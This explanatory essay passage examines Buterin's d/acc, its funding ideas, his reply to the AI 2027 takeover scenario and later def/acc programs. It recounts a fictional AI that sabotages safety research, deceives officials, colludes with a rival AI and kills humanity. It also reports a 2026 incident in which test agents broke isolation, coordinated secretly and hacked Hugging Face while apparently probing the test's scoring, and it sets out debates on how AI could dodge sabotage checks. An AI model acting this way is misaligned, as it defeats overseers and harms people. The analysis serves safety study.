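Buterin connects the two ends through the idea of empowerment, which he takes from Europe's Pirate Party movements of the late 2000s. He wants people to have both negative freedom, which is freedom from interference by other people, governments and superintelligent machines, and positive freedom, which is having the knowledge and resources to shape their own lives. An air filter mainly helps with negative freedom, while a good school or a cheap medical scanner helps more with positive freedom.

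### Why crypto communities?

Buterin gave cryptocurrency users and developers a larger role in the 2025 essay. He describes d/acc as extending their values, such as decentralization and resistance to censorship, to other kinds of technology. They also already need some of the tools that d/acc calls for. For example, a program that holds millions of dollars on Ethereum has to be very secure, so its developers have reason to improve formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that software does what its designers specified. Hospitals and power companies could use the same methods.

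He also thinks crypto communities are good places to test d/acc technologies, because their members like trying new things and often meet in person. This helps most with tools that work only if a whole group adopts them. At Edge City, a temporary community in Chiang Mai, people used an app called Cursive to find others who shared their interests without revealing the rest of their answers. The app used fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

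Such tests can show whether a tool works and is pleasant to use, but they are weak evidence that the public will want it, because people who travel to Thailand for such a community are probably unusually patient with new software. Crypto's reputation for scams could also put off people who would otherwise like a vaccine project or an air-quality network.

### How to pay for things that everyone can use

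Buterin thinks crypto communities can also test ways to fund public goods. D/acc's preference for openness makes funding harder, because a company that publishes its vaccine recipe can't easily charge everyone who uses it. Some of Balvi's grantees have built successful businesses on open-source work, but other important projects need continuing support.

Buterin takes two objections to public-goods funding seriously. Governments have used public goods to justify heavy-handed central planning, and donors often pay for what sounds good or for people they know. Quadratic funding helps with the first objection because many small donors decide where the money goes. But it can become a popularity contest in which developers spend much of their time campaigning and donors overlook software that works in the background. Optimism, a blockchain project, instead lets a smaller group of experts reward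 projects for completed work. This reduces the popularity problem but gives the experts' friends more influence.

Deep funding is Buterin's attempt to do better. Jurors compare how much two projects contributed to a third, because people are bad at judging a project's value to all of humanity. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Suppose donors give $100,000 to an app. Jurors might decide that the app's team deserves 40% of the credit and that software library A contributed three times as much as library B. The team would get $40,000, A would get $45,000 and B $15,000, and each library would pass on part of its share to the projects it relied on. Jurors would judge only a small random sample of these relationships, and competing AI models would estimate the rest. The system would give the most weight to the combination of models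 that best matched the jurors' answers. Someone could still enter a model that favored their own projects where no juror had checked, though random sampling and competition should make this harder.

Buterin doesn't expect any of these methods to be perfect, but he wants them to fund public goods about as well as markets fund private ones, so that good developers can afford to keep their work open. The methods would help most if superintelligence is decades away. If it is five years away, a government or a rich donor could probably pay for vaccines and filters much sooner than a new funding system could.

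He left some parts of the 2023 essay out of the new one without saying that he had changed his mind about them.

| Change in 2025 | Parts of the program |
|---|---|
| Added | Liability for harm caused by AI, the soft pause, the survive-thrive axis, a larger role for crypto communities, deep funding |
| Dropped | The reply to Andreessen, the suggestion that a ban might be popular, the discussion of polytheistic AI |
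| Kept | The preference for defense, the distrust of central control, the plan to build AI tools first and merge with machines later |

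## Do AI takeover scenarios wrongly assume that human defenses stand still?

Six months after the 2025 essay, Buterin applied d/acc to a detailed story about how a superintelligence could kill everyone. He argued that the AI in the story gains enormous new powers but human defenses hardly improve. One of the story's writers replied that the defenses might improve, but that the same AI would be building them.

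### How the AI wins

The story is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It has two endings, and Buterin replied to the one in which the United States races China and everyone dies. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain relies on an AI, Agent-4, for most of its research. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals aren't the ones its developers tried to give it. It wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it cares about humans roughly as much as most people care about insects. Safety researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work, but a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives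 votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins over officials mainly by giving excellent advice and lobbying well. After December 2027, people probably have no plausible chance of keeping control. In 2028 Agent-5 secretly makes a deal with DeepCent's AI, and each tells its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments let the AIs direct a military build-up, and by the end of the year new factories are making a million robots a month.

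A single AI, Consensus-1, ends up controlling the world. In mid-2030, less than three years after the committee's vote, it decides that people are in its way. It kills most of them within hours with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

### What Buterin thinks is missing

Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but *My response to AI 2027* (2025) focuses mostly on how people die in the scenario. By 2029, cancer and aging are curable and minds can be uploaded to computers, yet a year later people seem about as easy to infect as they are today. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

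He admits that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he considers them realistic in a world where AI has already transformed manufacturing and medicine.

Against a biological attack, Buterin relies on the clean air, constant testing and stronger immunity that d/acc already promotes. He guesses that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling infected people immediately to stay home by a factor of 3, and modestly boosting immunity in the nose and lungs by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10–20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

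That is true only near the top of his range. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 gives 0.7 to 1, so outbreaks would shrink or stay level. Dividing by 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would still spread. The combined factor also depends on how many buildings have the equipment. If half of all transmission happened in buildings without it, better air would cut transmission by a factor of only 1.6, and the combined factor would fall from 18 to 7.2.

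Buterin wants local authorities to run this protection, which would have to be working by mid-2030. Devices that read the genetic sequence of any virus in the air could raise the alarm while a disease was still spreading unnoticed. He also imagines wearable devices that make and inject treatments as soon as a new infection appears. He concedes that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but he thinks the AI might be deterred from attacking if there were a good chance that its attack would partly fail.

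Deterrence works best on an AI that has a lot to lose. An AI that values its present position at 80 and total control at 100, and would lose everything if an attack failed, should attack only if its chance of success is above 80%. But by 2030 Consensus-1 commands the robots and drones of the world's two largest economies, so it might lose very little if an attack failed.

**Hacking.** None of this protection would help if Consensus-1 could switch it off remotely. Many security professionals think the best defenders can ever do is fix flaws as people discover them, but Buterin expects better bug-finding tools to favor defenders in the long run. He cites a chart of falling bug rates in the most carefully written code, which is weak evidence because the numbers come from a survey that an AI tool compiled for him.

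Software developers would do most of this work, and makers of important hardware would have to produce it in a way that others could verify. They would need to finish before an attacker had a superhuman bug finder that nobody else could use. Buterin expects some bugs to remain, partly because people's intentions are complicated and partly because companies would rather add features than perfect unimportant code. He doesn't think either reason applies to the systems that keep people alive.

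In the story, a hundred million copies of a superintelligence think 2,400 times as fast as a human. He also tells skeptics that if these copies couldn't write code without serious security flaws, superintelligence would be much less powerful than Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine. This is a good argument about what is technically possible, but it doesn't establish that the copies would want to secure anyone else's computers.

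Consensus-1 could also convince people that they don't need defenses. Buterin wants people to get their information from more varied sources and to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an analyst that was only slightly less capable. An early example of this kind of help is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that checks links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors.

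He doubts that everyone could have such an analyst in time. If everything important happens within one election cycle, as in *AI 2027*, he thinks it would be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key company employees. Many of them already consult several AIs before making a decision.

This part of the reply misses how persuasion works in the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their plot would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 gives officials useful advice, and they gradually trust it with more. An analyst that can spot a scam might find nothing wrong with any single piece of that advice.

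### A less vulnerable world

Buterin still wants to slow AI down. He thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and even less dangerous in thirty, because people would have more time to prepare.

He disagrees much more with people who want one well-meaning side to get far ahead. He thinks defense is unrealistic mainly in worlds where one AI is far ahead of all the others, so a plan to create and align such an AI would leave everyone unprotected if the alignment failed. This makes him more worried about efforts to race China and to oppose all open-weights AI, although he doesn't think publishing a model justifies speeding up the most advanced AI.

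Vitalik Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", meaning he prefers protecting potential victims to tracking down every attacker. A powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and use it for attack, but an air filter would be much less useful for that purpose.

Kokotajlo agreed that building one dominant AI isn't the only way forward, and that hostility to open source is becoming riskier. He also prefers armor to hunting down attackers when both are possible. But he pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He thinks superintelligence is a similar case, in which the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be trustworthy.

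### Who would build the defenses?

Kokotajlo didn't accept that *AI 2027* contradicts itself. In the scenario he imagines, the leading AI companies have absorbed, partnered with or crushed their competitors by 2028. People get amazing technologies, but nearly all of them come from AIs working toward the wrong goals, and there is no friendly second-strongest AI to install the filters.

He also conceded that the story doesn't spell this out. Buterin had therefore found a real gap in it, though not the one he described. In Kokotajlo's version of the future, defenses could improve greatly and still fail, because everyone would depend on the same suppliers.

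Kokotajlo accepted that a rival with a trustworthy AI could prepare for any particular attack in time. But he feared that even a six-month lead would be too long, since the stronger AI could think of an attack its rival hadn't considered. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. However, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected that making it trustworthy would set the company back by more than three months.

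The researcher Tom Davidson replied that six months might not matter so much, because an AI that wants to take over the world also has to build factories and robots, which takes years. He thought Buterin's argument was a reason to be happier about only one lab solving alignment, and to oppose merging all the labs into one project. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, begins with four competitors in 2027.

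Having several AIs helps only if they don't work together against people. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought that if all of them were misaligned, they might overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson answered that one of them could do better by exposing the others for a reward, and that people could use courts and contracts to make the promise of a reward credible. Thane Ruthenis didn't believe people could enforce a bargain with something so much cleverer than themselves.

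The AI researcher Abram Demski raised the problem that if one defensive technology could stop a takeover, the AIs could sabotage it by failing to invent it or by making a poor version. Davidson suggested a test in which the company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asks human experts for theirs. If the AI left out an excellent idea, that would be suspicious, and the company could train it not to do so again.

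Kokotajlo thought the AI could easily survive this. It could loudly support many d/acc projects and neglect only the few that would stop it. Some employees might suspect what it was doing, but they would struggle to persuade the rest, since people can honestly disagree about which projects to fund. He granted that it would be different if the whole company cared about d/acc and distrusted its AI.

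AI sabotage is a serious problem for defenses that only a superintelligence could design, such as Buterin's wearable device. It is much less serious for an ordinary air filter, which engineers understand well and can install before any AI is capable of sabotaging it. This is a reason to start early with simple equipment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people would start building defenses early. Some people had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots. Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, asked everyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had already built an AI that could talk these people out of their delusions. He added that even Covid hadn't led governments to shut down gain-of-function research, let alone invest heavily in defenses. Buterin had similarly complained that nobody was paying for cheap pandemic measures. Yudkowsky's objection is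 stronger against Buterin's forecast than against his advice.

Even good protection against disease and hacking might not be enough. Kokotajlo's example was France, which could make its power grid and computer networks unhackable and still lose a war against the combined robot armies of America and China. He agreed that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one he helped write. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, running to 2035, and predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who builds the loyal analysts and when.

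### When more effort helps the attacker first

Buterin and his critics disagree partly about what happens when attackers and defenders both get better tools. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in some conflicts such improvements help the attacker first and the defender later.

Take a program with N flaws that nobody has discovered. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker is left with this many usable flaws:

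min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If there are ten flaws and each side finds five, the attacker can expect to use 5 × (10 − 5) / 10, or 2.5 of them. The table shows what happens as both sides improve equally. The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows if each side finds exactly the number shown.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
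| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 5 | 2.5 | More than 99% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so better tools give the attacker more flaws to exploit. Later the defender has found so many that few remain for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a simple model of invasion. A wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because the attacker can go around it.

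The middle column supports Buterin's view of the long run, but the last column supports his critics. An attacker who needs only one flaw is hardly worse off until the defender has found them all. A mostly secure system could be good enough for a shop that loses a little money to fraud each year, but not for a city whose residents need the system to survive.

The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, which defenders must find faster than they appear. It also leaves out that attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore considered the short-term effect of automatic bug-finding ambiguous, but thought the long-term effect would clearly favor defense if the tools became good enough to find a large majority of flaws.

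Attackers and defenders may not improve equally. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which looks at organizations that are slow to adopt new technology, points out that the result matters only if companies invest in defense. If an attacker finds all ten flaws in a hospital's software and the hospital finds and fixes only two, the attacker can still exploit the other eight.

Most important systems have more than one layer of protection, and an attacker has to get through every layer before anyone notices. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of at least one breach depends heavily on how fast the attacker moves compared with how fast the defender detects the attack. For example, if an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of five layers unnoticed, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. If faster tools raise that chance to 20%, about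 one in 3,000 does.

Defenders can also slow attacks down by requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting how quickly data leaves a network, or locking an account after suspicious behavior. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms, so a faster AI may not be able to use all its speed.

More investment by both sides doesn't always end up favoring the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe's counterexample is a ship under missile attack. If each side fires ten missiles and each interceptor has an 80% chance of success, two missiles get through on average. If each side fires a hundred, 20 get through. The defender would eventually win only if it could fill the sky with enough interceptors to block every missile, but the interceptors would probably get in one another's way first.

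They left attacks with pathogens for future work, so their result can't settle Buterin's biological case. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that biotechnology may favor the attacker even when the defender has the better AI. A very capable model might not find a cure for something that a somewhat weaker model helped design. Buterin's emphasis on clean air partly avoids this problem, because a filter can remove a virus from a room even if nobody knows how to treat the disease. Filters also don't have to be perfect to end an outbreak.

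*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking which side has the advantage probably isn't very useful, because the goal is to push the balance toward defense in either case. That is a good reason to fund d/acc projects without first settling the question. But it doesn't help Buterin show that the projects would stop a superintelligence, because that depends on how far the balance has moved by the time an attack comes.

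### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A real case came in 2026, a year after Buterin's reply, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

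METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation on 26 August. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated about 1,200 agents from one another, but the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

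The incident weakens the hope that AIs won't cooperate without permission. But it is limited evidence about Finnveden's worry, because the agents belonged to one company and were taking the same test. Rival AIs with different goals would have more reason to betray each other.

The attack lasted about three days, and OpenAI took another week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. The case fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's early stage, when better tools help attackers more than defenders. Buterin could accept this, since he has never claimed that today's computers are secure. But his long-run argument would matter little if an AI did irreparable damage before defenders caught up.

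### What a proof can't cover

In September 2026, Buterin claimed that security favors defenders once people can mathematically prove whole programs secure. Such proofs would let defenders reach the last row of the table without hunting for flaws one at a time. If a proof rules out a certain kind of flaw throughout a program, a cleverer attacker gains nothing by searching for it there.

The proof has to cover the whole program. If engineers verify only the password check in a bank's software, an attacker can look for a way in through the code that prints statements. The proof also has to rest on correct assumptions about the hardware, which is one reason Buterin wants chips that outsiders can check.

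He cautioned that somebody has to define "secure" before anyone can prove that a system is secure. Suppose engineers prove that a cryptocurrency wallet never sends money without its owner's signature. A thief then couldn't use a bug in the wallet to forge a payment, but could still trick the owner into signing one, and the wallet would send the money as specified.

The same difficulty applies to AI agents. A company can specify that an agent must never open a certain file, and software around the agent can enforce that rule. It is much harder to write a rule that forbids everything the company would object to if it had thought of it. Buterin recognized this problem in 2025, when he listed the complexity of human intentions as a reason some bugs would survive.

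Proofs also protect only the programs that someone has proved secure. Most existing software has no such proof, and much of it would need rewriting before anyone could produce one. Buterin wanted more time for this work when he praised Moonshot in October.

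## How did founders, investors and foresight groups adapt it?

Kokotajlo had asked who would build Buterin's defenses, and when. By 2025 start-up investors, AI safety groups and Ethereum users were all trying to build them, some under the name "d/acc" and others under "def/acc". Nearly all kept Buterin's focus on defense, but they agreed much less about whether the results should also be decentralized or democratic.

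### Entrepreneur First's shield

Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First (EF), a London investor that backs people before they have a company, and often before they have an idea. In 2023 he took time off to help lead the negotiations for the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. When he returned, he wondered what he could do about AI from the private sector. He decided on a def/acc program for founders, which he announced on 20 May 2024. 80,000 Hours promoted it along with its interview of Buterin.

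*Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) describes two ways to deal with a dangerous technology. Governments can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating it, or people can "strengthen the shield" by building better protection. The threats Clifford considers include pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war. Whatever one thinks of regulation, he considers better defensive technology "close to a free lunch".

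Clifford recommends Buterin's 2023 essay and quotes its argument that people must deliberately choose which technologies to develop. He keeps "defensive" and "differential" but never mentions decentralization or democracy. A start-up that sold deepfake detection only to governments would fit his definition but not the decentralized and democratic parts of Buterin's. Clifford comes closest to these ideas when he asks for technology that preserves human agency and suggests "Community notes for everything".

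The "free lunch" is doubtful even for missile defense, one of his own examples. Jervis pointed out that protection such as forts and antiaircraft missiles can make it safer for a government to attack somebody else.

EF paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas. If it then chose to invest, it paid $125,000 for 8% of the company and added another $125,000 that would turn into shares later. Clifford recruited advisers including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; Kate Bingham, who had led Britain's vaccine task force; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

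Microsoft offered the start-ups up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits and became the group's exclusive cloud partner. In its announcement, Microsoft added democratic values and open institutions to what def/acc should preserve. But a start-up that runs everything in one company's data centers depends on a central provider, which is the kind of dependence Buterin wants to reduce.

Rudolf Laine was an early member of the def/acc program, according to *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, says he later co-founded Workshop Labs and then joined the AI company Thinking Machines. It is unclear whether Workshop Labs grew out of the def/acc program. Laine also co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse* with Luke Drago. They fear that once machines do most of the work, governments and companies will have little reason to look after ordinary people,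 and they want AI spread widely enough to prevent this. Their view is closer to Buterin's position than to Clifford's announcement.

Clifford now describes def/acc as a program he ran in 2024. He has since become EF's non-executive chair and leads international affairs at Anthropic. His version of def/acc never included an objection to a few companies building the most powerful AI, so his role at Anthropic is consistent with it.

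Years before anyone used either label, EF had also backed Aztec, a company that fits Buterin's definition. Aztec uses zero-knowledge proofs to make transactions on Ethereum private. Its co-founder Zac Williamson spoke about privacy at a d/acc event in Singapore in 2025.

### Can defense make a profit?

Prince and Josh, two EF interns, made a fuller case for start-ups in *Hacking away at p doom*. They argue that people in AI safety think hard about whether their work points in a good direction but too little about its size. A charity can grow only as fast as its donors allow, while a successful company can raise far more from investors.

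The interns tested the idea with a 12-hour hackathon, an event where small teams build a working prototype. More than 160 people registered for about 30 places. Each team had to make something that improved AI safety and could grow into a business big enough to interest venture capitalists. The interns called the subject AI "security" because they thought this would appeal to more people than "safety".

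The second condition excludes many projects. Suppose an investor puts $125,000 into each of 20 companies for 8% of each, and wants to triple its money. If only one company succeeds, the investor's share of it must be worth $7.5 million, so the company must be worth about $94 million, even if later investment doesn't dilute that share. A maker of security software might reach that value, but a team that publishes a free design for an air filter almost certainly won't, even if the filter prevents many infections.

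Prince and Josh admit that the profit motive may pull a company away from safety, and they have no firm answer. They compare safety companies to one slice in a stack of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but a threat has to get through every slice. That is a reasonable argument for having some safety companies, but it doesn't help with projects that no investor will fund.

BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI risks, helped the interns run their event and then organized a larger one in November 2025. BlueDot Impact's *def/acc hackathon* (2025) describes a weekend event for teams in London, co-hosted by Apart Research, and promises more than 1,000 participants worldwide. People also gathered in San Francisco, New York and Toronto. Halcyon Futures, which backs people working on AI risks, sponsored the event. According to Trajectory Labs' *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon*,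 the best teams would share $10,000, and the most promising could go to London for a week of help with starting an organization.

Some of the suggested projects would fit on Buterin's list, such as testing sewage for new viruses or proving that important software is free of certain kinds of flaws. Another was a tool to rewrite old programs from C and C++ into Rust. In the older languages, a programming mistake can let a program write data outside the memory set aside for it, which an attacker can use to take control. Rust rejects most such code before it runs. Trajectory Labs attributes 70% of vulnerabilities to memory errors, about the same share that Microsoft and Google have reported for their own large programs. At that rate, even a perfect conversion to Rust would leave about 30% of vulnerabilities in place.

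BlueDot also counts methods for controlling AI itself as defense. For example, a company might use a trusted, weaker model to read everything a stronger model does and report suspicious actions to a person. In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, this is a safety technology, while an air filter is a defensive one. This difference affects who controls the technology. A family can install a filter without asking anyone, but only the company that runs an AI can attach a monitor to it and see the reports.

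BlueDot Impact's *DEF/ACC Hackathon* (2025), held in San Francisco, justified the work by saying that a biology student with some computing power and the Chinese model Kimi "can now explore dangerous pathogen designs". Exploring a design is much easier than making a working virus, as Xing's doubts about AI and pathogens suggest. Sewage tests and better screening of DNA orders would still be worth having, because their usefulness doesn't depend on how the attacker got the idea.

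One of the judges in San Francisco, Esben Kran, also founded Seldon Lab, which invests in AI safety and security start-ups. A listing by Effective Altruism describes a three-month program with up to $500,000 for each of five to ten teams. The program covers areas such as formal verification, insurance for AI and limits on computing power.

### When "defense" means an army

Clifford says def/acc isn't "(just)" about technology for the military, so military technology is part of it. He mentions missile defense first, and he also asks what governments will need against terrorists who have powerful hacking tools. Schmidt, his adviser, had by then started a company to make drones for Ukraine. In July 2025 another company he led, Swift Beat, agreed to supply the country with interceptors that shoot down Russian drones, along with drones for reconnaissance and attack. The def/acc program had no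 part in this, but someone could support both for the same reasons.

People used the word "defense" to include attack long before Buterin adopted it. The United States had a Department of War until 1947, and two years later Congress named its successor the Department of Defense. Military companies often describe their offensive weapons as defense too. Anduril, an American company backed by Andreessen's firm, first sold surveillance towers and later added drones that ram other drones. It introduced drones that carry explosives and crash into their targets in 2022, and a family of cruise missiles in 2024. In Germany, Helsing says it exists to protect democracies, and its products include a strike drone with a range of up to 100 kilometers. Its chairman, the Spotify founder Daniel Ek, is also one of its main investors.

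Investors in these companies can argue that free countries survive only if their enemies are afraid to attack them. They can also argue that destroying rockets before launch can cost less than intercepting them. If an enemy stores 1,000 rockets in a depot and each interceptor costs $50,000, shooting down every rocket would cost at least $50 million. A $1 million missile might destroy the depot before most of the rockets leave it. A country that limits itself to interceptors could run out of money while its enemy still has rockets.

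But a government planning to start a war would want the same missile. The neighbor knows this, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire its rockets before it loses them. Both countries might have been safer if neither could hit the other's depots. An interceptor doesn't create pressure to fire first in the same way, and a bomb shelter or a mine-clearing robot hardly creates it at all. These seem the best options for anyone who wants to do military work and stay close to d/acc.

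Military technology also strengthens the government that owns it. Software that combines pictures from many cameras to find a tank could help find the organizers of a protest. Armed drones would carry out orders that soldiers might have refused, which weakens a protection Buterin values. His doubts about who will control a weapon in the next war also apply fully to strike drones.

The argument that being conquered is worse for freedom than having a strong army is a good reason to supply Ukraine, but it doesn't make the weapons defensive in Buterin's sense. The other words change their meanings too. "Democratic" now describes the country that owns the weapon rather than how people take part in decisions about it. "Differential" now means being ahead of a rival country, whereas Buterin wanted protection to be ahead of attack. Decentralization largely disappears, although cheap drones let a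 small army resist a large one.

### Foresight and resilience

The Foresight Institute descends more directly from Drexler's "active shields". Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* came out, to prepare for nanotechnology. It now runs workshops and gives grants in several fields, and its AI safety grants cover computer security, cryptography, brain technology and the risks of having many AIs interact. Most of these areas are also on Buterin's list.

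In 2025 the institute's *AI Pathways* project described two versions of 2035, one that follows d/acc and one in which people mostly build AI tools and avoid autonomous agents. Buterin would combine them, since he wants tools first and relies on defenses against people who misuse them. Separating them is still useful because they could fail for different reasons. The d/acc world would have many powerful AIs, and its defenses might not arrive in time. A world of tools would need some way to prevent people from building agents.

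The two futures also partly answer Kokotajlo, who had challenged Buterin to produce a scenario that runs to 2035. A scenario can't show that d/acc would work, but it can make a vague plan easier to criticize because its writers have to say who installs the filters and who pays for them.

AI policy researchers reached similar conclusions through a different argument. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) argues that training an AI with a given ability gets cheaper over time, so more people can do it. Developers therefore become harder to control, and society has to get better at living with what they release. The paper distinguishes between avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage.

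D/acc concentrates on blocking attacks, more than on deterring them or repairing the damage. For example, a thief might clone a woman's voice and phone her father to ask for money. A law against such fraud may deter the thief. The father's bank can protect him by calling him back before it makes a large transfer, and can refund him if the money goes anyway. Buterin's essays give little attention to refunds, insurance and emergency services, though these would matter a great deal if defenses were good but imperfect.

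Bernardi and colleagues don't require any of this to be decentralized. Their argument would hold equally well if a national bank regulator ordered every bank to make the calls. Work on resilience therefore keeps the "defensive" part of d/acc and some of the "differential" part, but doesn't address who should have control.

### From Zuzalu to the d/acc days

Ethereum users kept more of the original idea, partly because Buterin was often present. Zuzalu, the community his circle set up in Montenegro, brought about 200 people together for two months in the spring of 2023, before d/acc had a name. They lived near each other and held sessions on subjects such as longevity, cryptography and AI. It was meant to test whether people who mostly knew each other online could form a real community for longer than a conference lasts.

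Other groups besides Edge City copied the format. Vitalia met in early 2024 in Próspera, a privately run zone on a Honduran island. The zone's lighter rules appealed to people working on experimental treatments for aging. Zuitzerland wants to settle somewhere permanently. Munro and Wang (2024), in *d/acc social tech from a swiss perspective*, present it as a "network state sandbox". A network state is an online community that acquires land and hopes existing countries will eventually recognize it. Munro and Wang want to build on what they call 700 years of decentralized government in Switzerland and spread d/acc's ways of governing beyond the country's borders.

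Power in Switzerland was decentralized among the ruling cantons, but for centuries some of them jointly ruled other territories, including what is now Thurgau, where the people had no say in it until 1798. A new community that chooses its own members could easily repeat this by being very democratic inside while offering nothing to its neighbors.

The largest early gathering under Buterin's label was the d/acc Discovery Day at Devcon in Bangkok, which Devcon (2024) scheduled for 14 November. Buterin organized it with Vincent Weisser and two others. Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* gives seven themes:

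- d/acc in general
- cryptocurrency technology as security technology
- public epistemics, meaning tools that help people work out together what is true
- defense against pandemics
- brain technology and longer life
- physical resilience
- decentralized AI

The announced speakers included Jay Baxter, who works on Community Notes; Juan Benet of the software company Protocol Labs; Shayne Coplan of the prediction market Polymarket; and Emad Mostaque, who used to run the AI company Stability AI. Most talks were about ten minutes long, but the recording of Mostaque's slot, *Open + Decentralized AI* (Mostaque, 2024), lasts only 25 seconds.

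A founder of Prime Intellect, which develops ways to train a model on computers in many places, gave the Devcon talk *A d/acc vision for decentralized ai*. Such training spreads power, but it could also weaken the soft pause that Buterin proposed two months after the talk. His switch for industrial chips would stop a scattered training run that relied on them, but it wouldn't work if developers learned to spread the training over enough ordinary computers.

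Prime Intellect later sponsored BlueDot's event in San Francisco, so the two camps overlap despite their different spellings. They are also linked through Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research. Clifford was its first chair, and Nicola Greco of ARIA was on the program of a d/acc day in Buenos Aires.

That event was one of several in 2025. ETHSF's *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley* (2025) was in March, and d/acc Day followed in Taipei with the same format. In Singapore on 30 September, the agenda for d/acc Day (2025) included a portable detector for airborne pathogens, the phone operating system GrapheneOS and a tool against deepfakes. The Singaporean government's technology agency gave a talk on open-source AI safety. There were also talks about city farming and 3D-printed devices for people with disabilities. Local food has some defensive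 value, but the devices don't protect anyone from an attack and belong at the "thrive" end of the axis that Buterin had added that January.

The morning of d/acc Day (2025), held in Buenos Aires on 19 November, was mostly about chips. The agenda included an effort to build "trustless" versions of a secure enclave, the sealed part of a chip that protects data even if the rest of the computer is infected. Today you usually have to take the manufacturer's word that the seal works, and the hope is that outsiders will be able to check. In the afternoon, speakers covered Long Covid, clean air and food waste, and Buterin led a panel on why it is so hard to build hardware in the open.

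The organizers gradually changed the meaning of the "d". In Bangkok they named all four requirements. In Berkeley, Taipei and Singapore they dropped "differential" and named decentralization, defense and democracy. "Differential" is the hardest requirement to fit into a series of short talks by people with something to demonstrate, because it means asking which inventions should wait. In Buenos Aires "democracy" became "democratized access", which is different because a cheap air sensor, for example, gives people access to information but no vote in decisions.

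### Gitcoin's map

In 2026 Kevin Owocki, a co-founder of Gitcoin, tried to turn this collection of projects into an organized field. He complained that d/acc was "a banner without an army" because nobody had listed all the projects, checked whether they were defensive or built a reliable way to pay for them.

Owocki's *d/acc Market Map* (February 2026) sorts existing projects by two of Buterin's distinctions, atoms versus bits and survive versus thrive. He finds the digital half far more developed than the physical half. The map is broad, covering encrypted messaging, open chip designs, village power grids and services that pay salaries by the second in cryptocurrency.

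MACI, a voting system on the map, is a clearer case of defense. Bribing a voter works only if the voter can prove how he voted. MACI lets him replace his vote in secret, so he can show the briber one vote and have another counted. The coordinator who decrypts the votes can't falsify the result, but voters still have to trust the coordinator not to reveal how they voted.

Owocki thinks the parts of the map depend on each other. Zero-knowledge proofs protect people's identities, reliable identities make it possible to fund projects democratically, and that funding pays for defenses against disease. Judging by Owocki's own figures, the last link seems weak so far, because one wealthy donor, Buterin, decided to give most of the money for biological defense. His two science funds, Balvi and Kanro, have given out more than $400 million, while quadratic funding through Gitcoin has distributed just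 over $60 million for all purposes.

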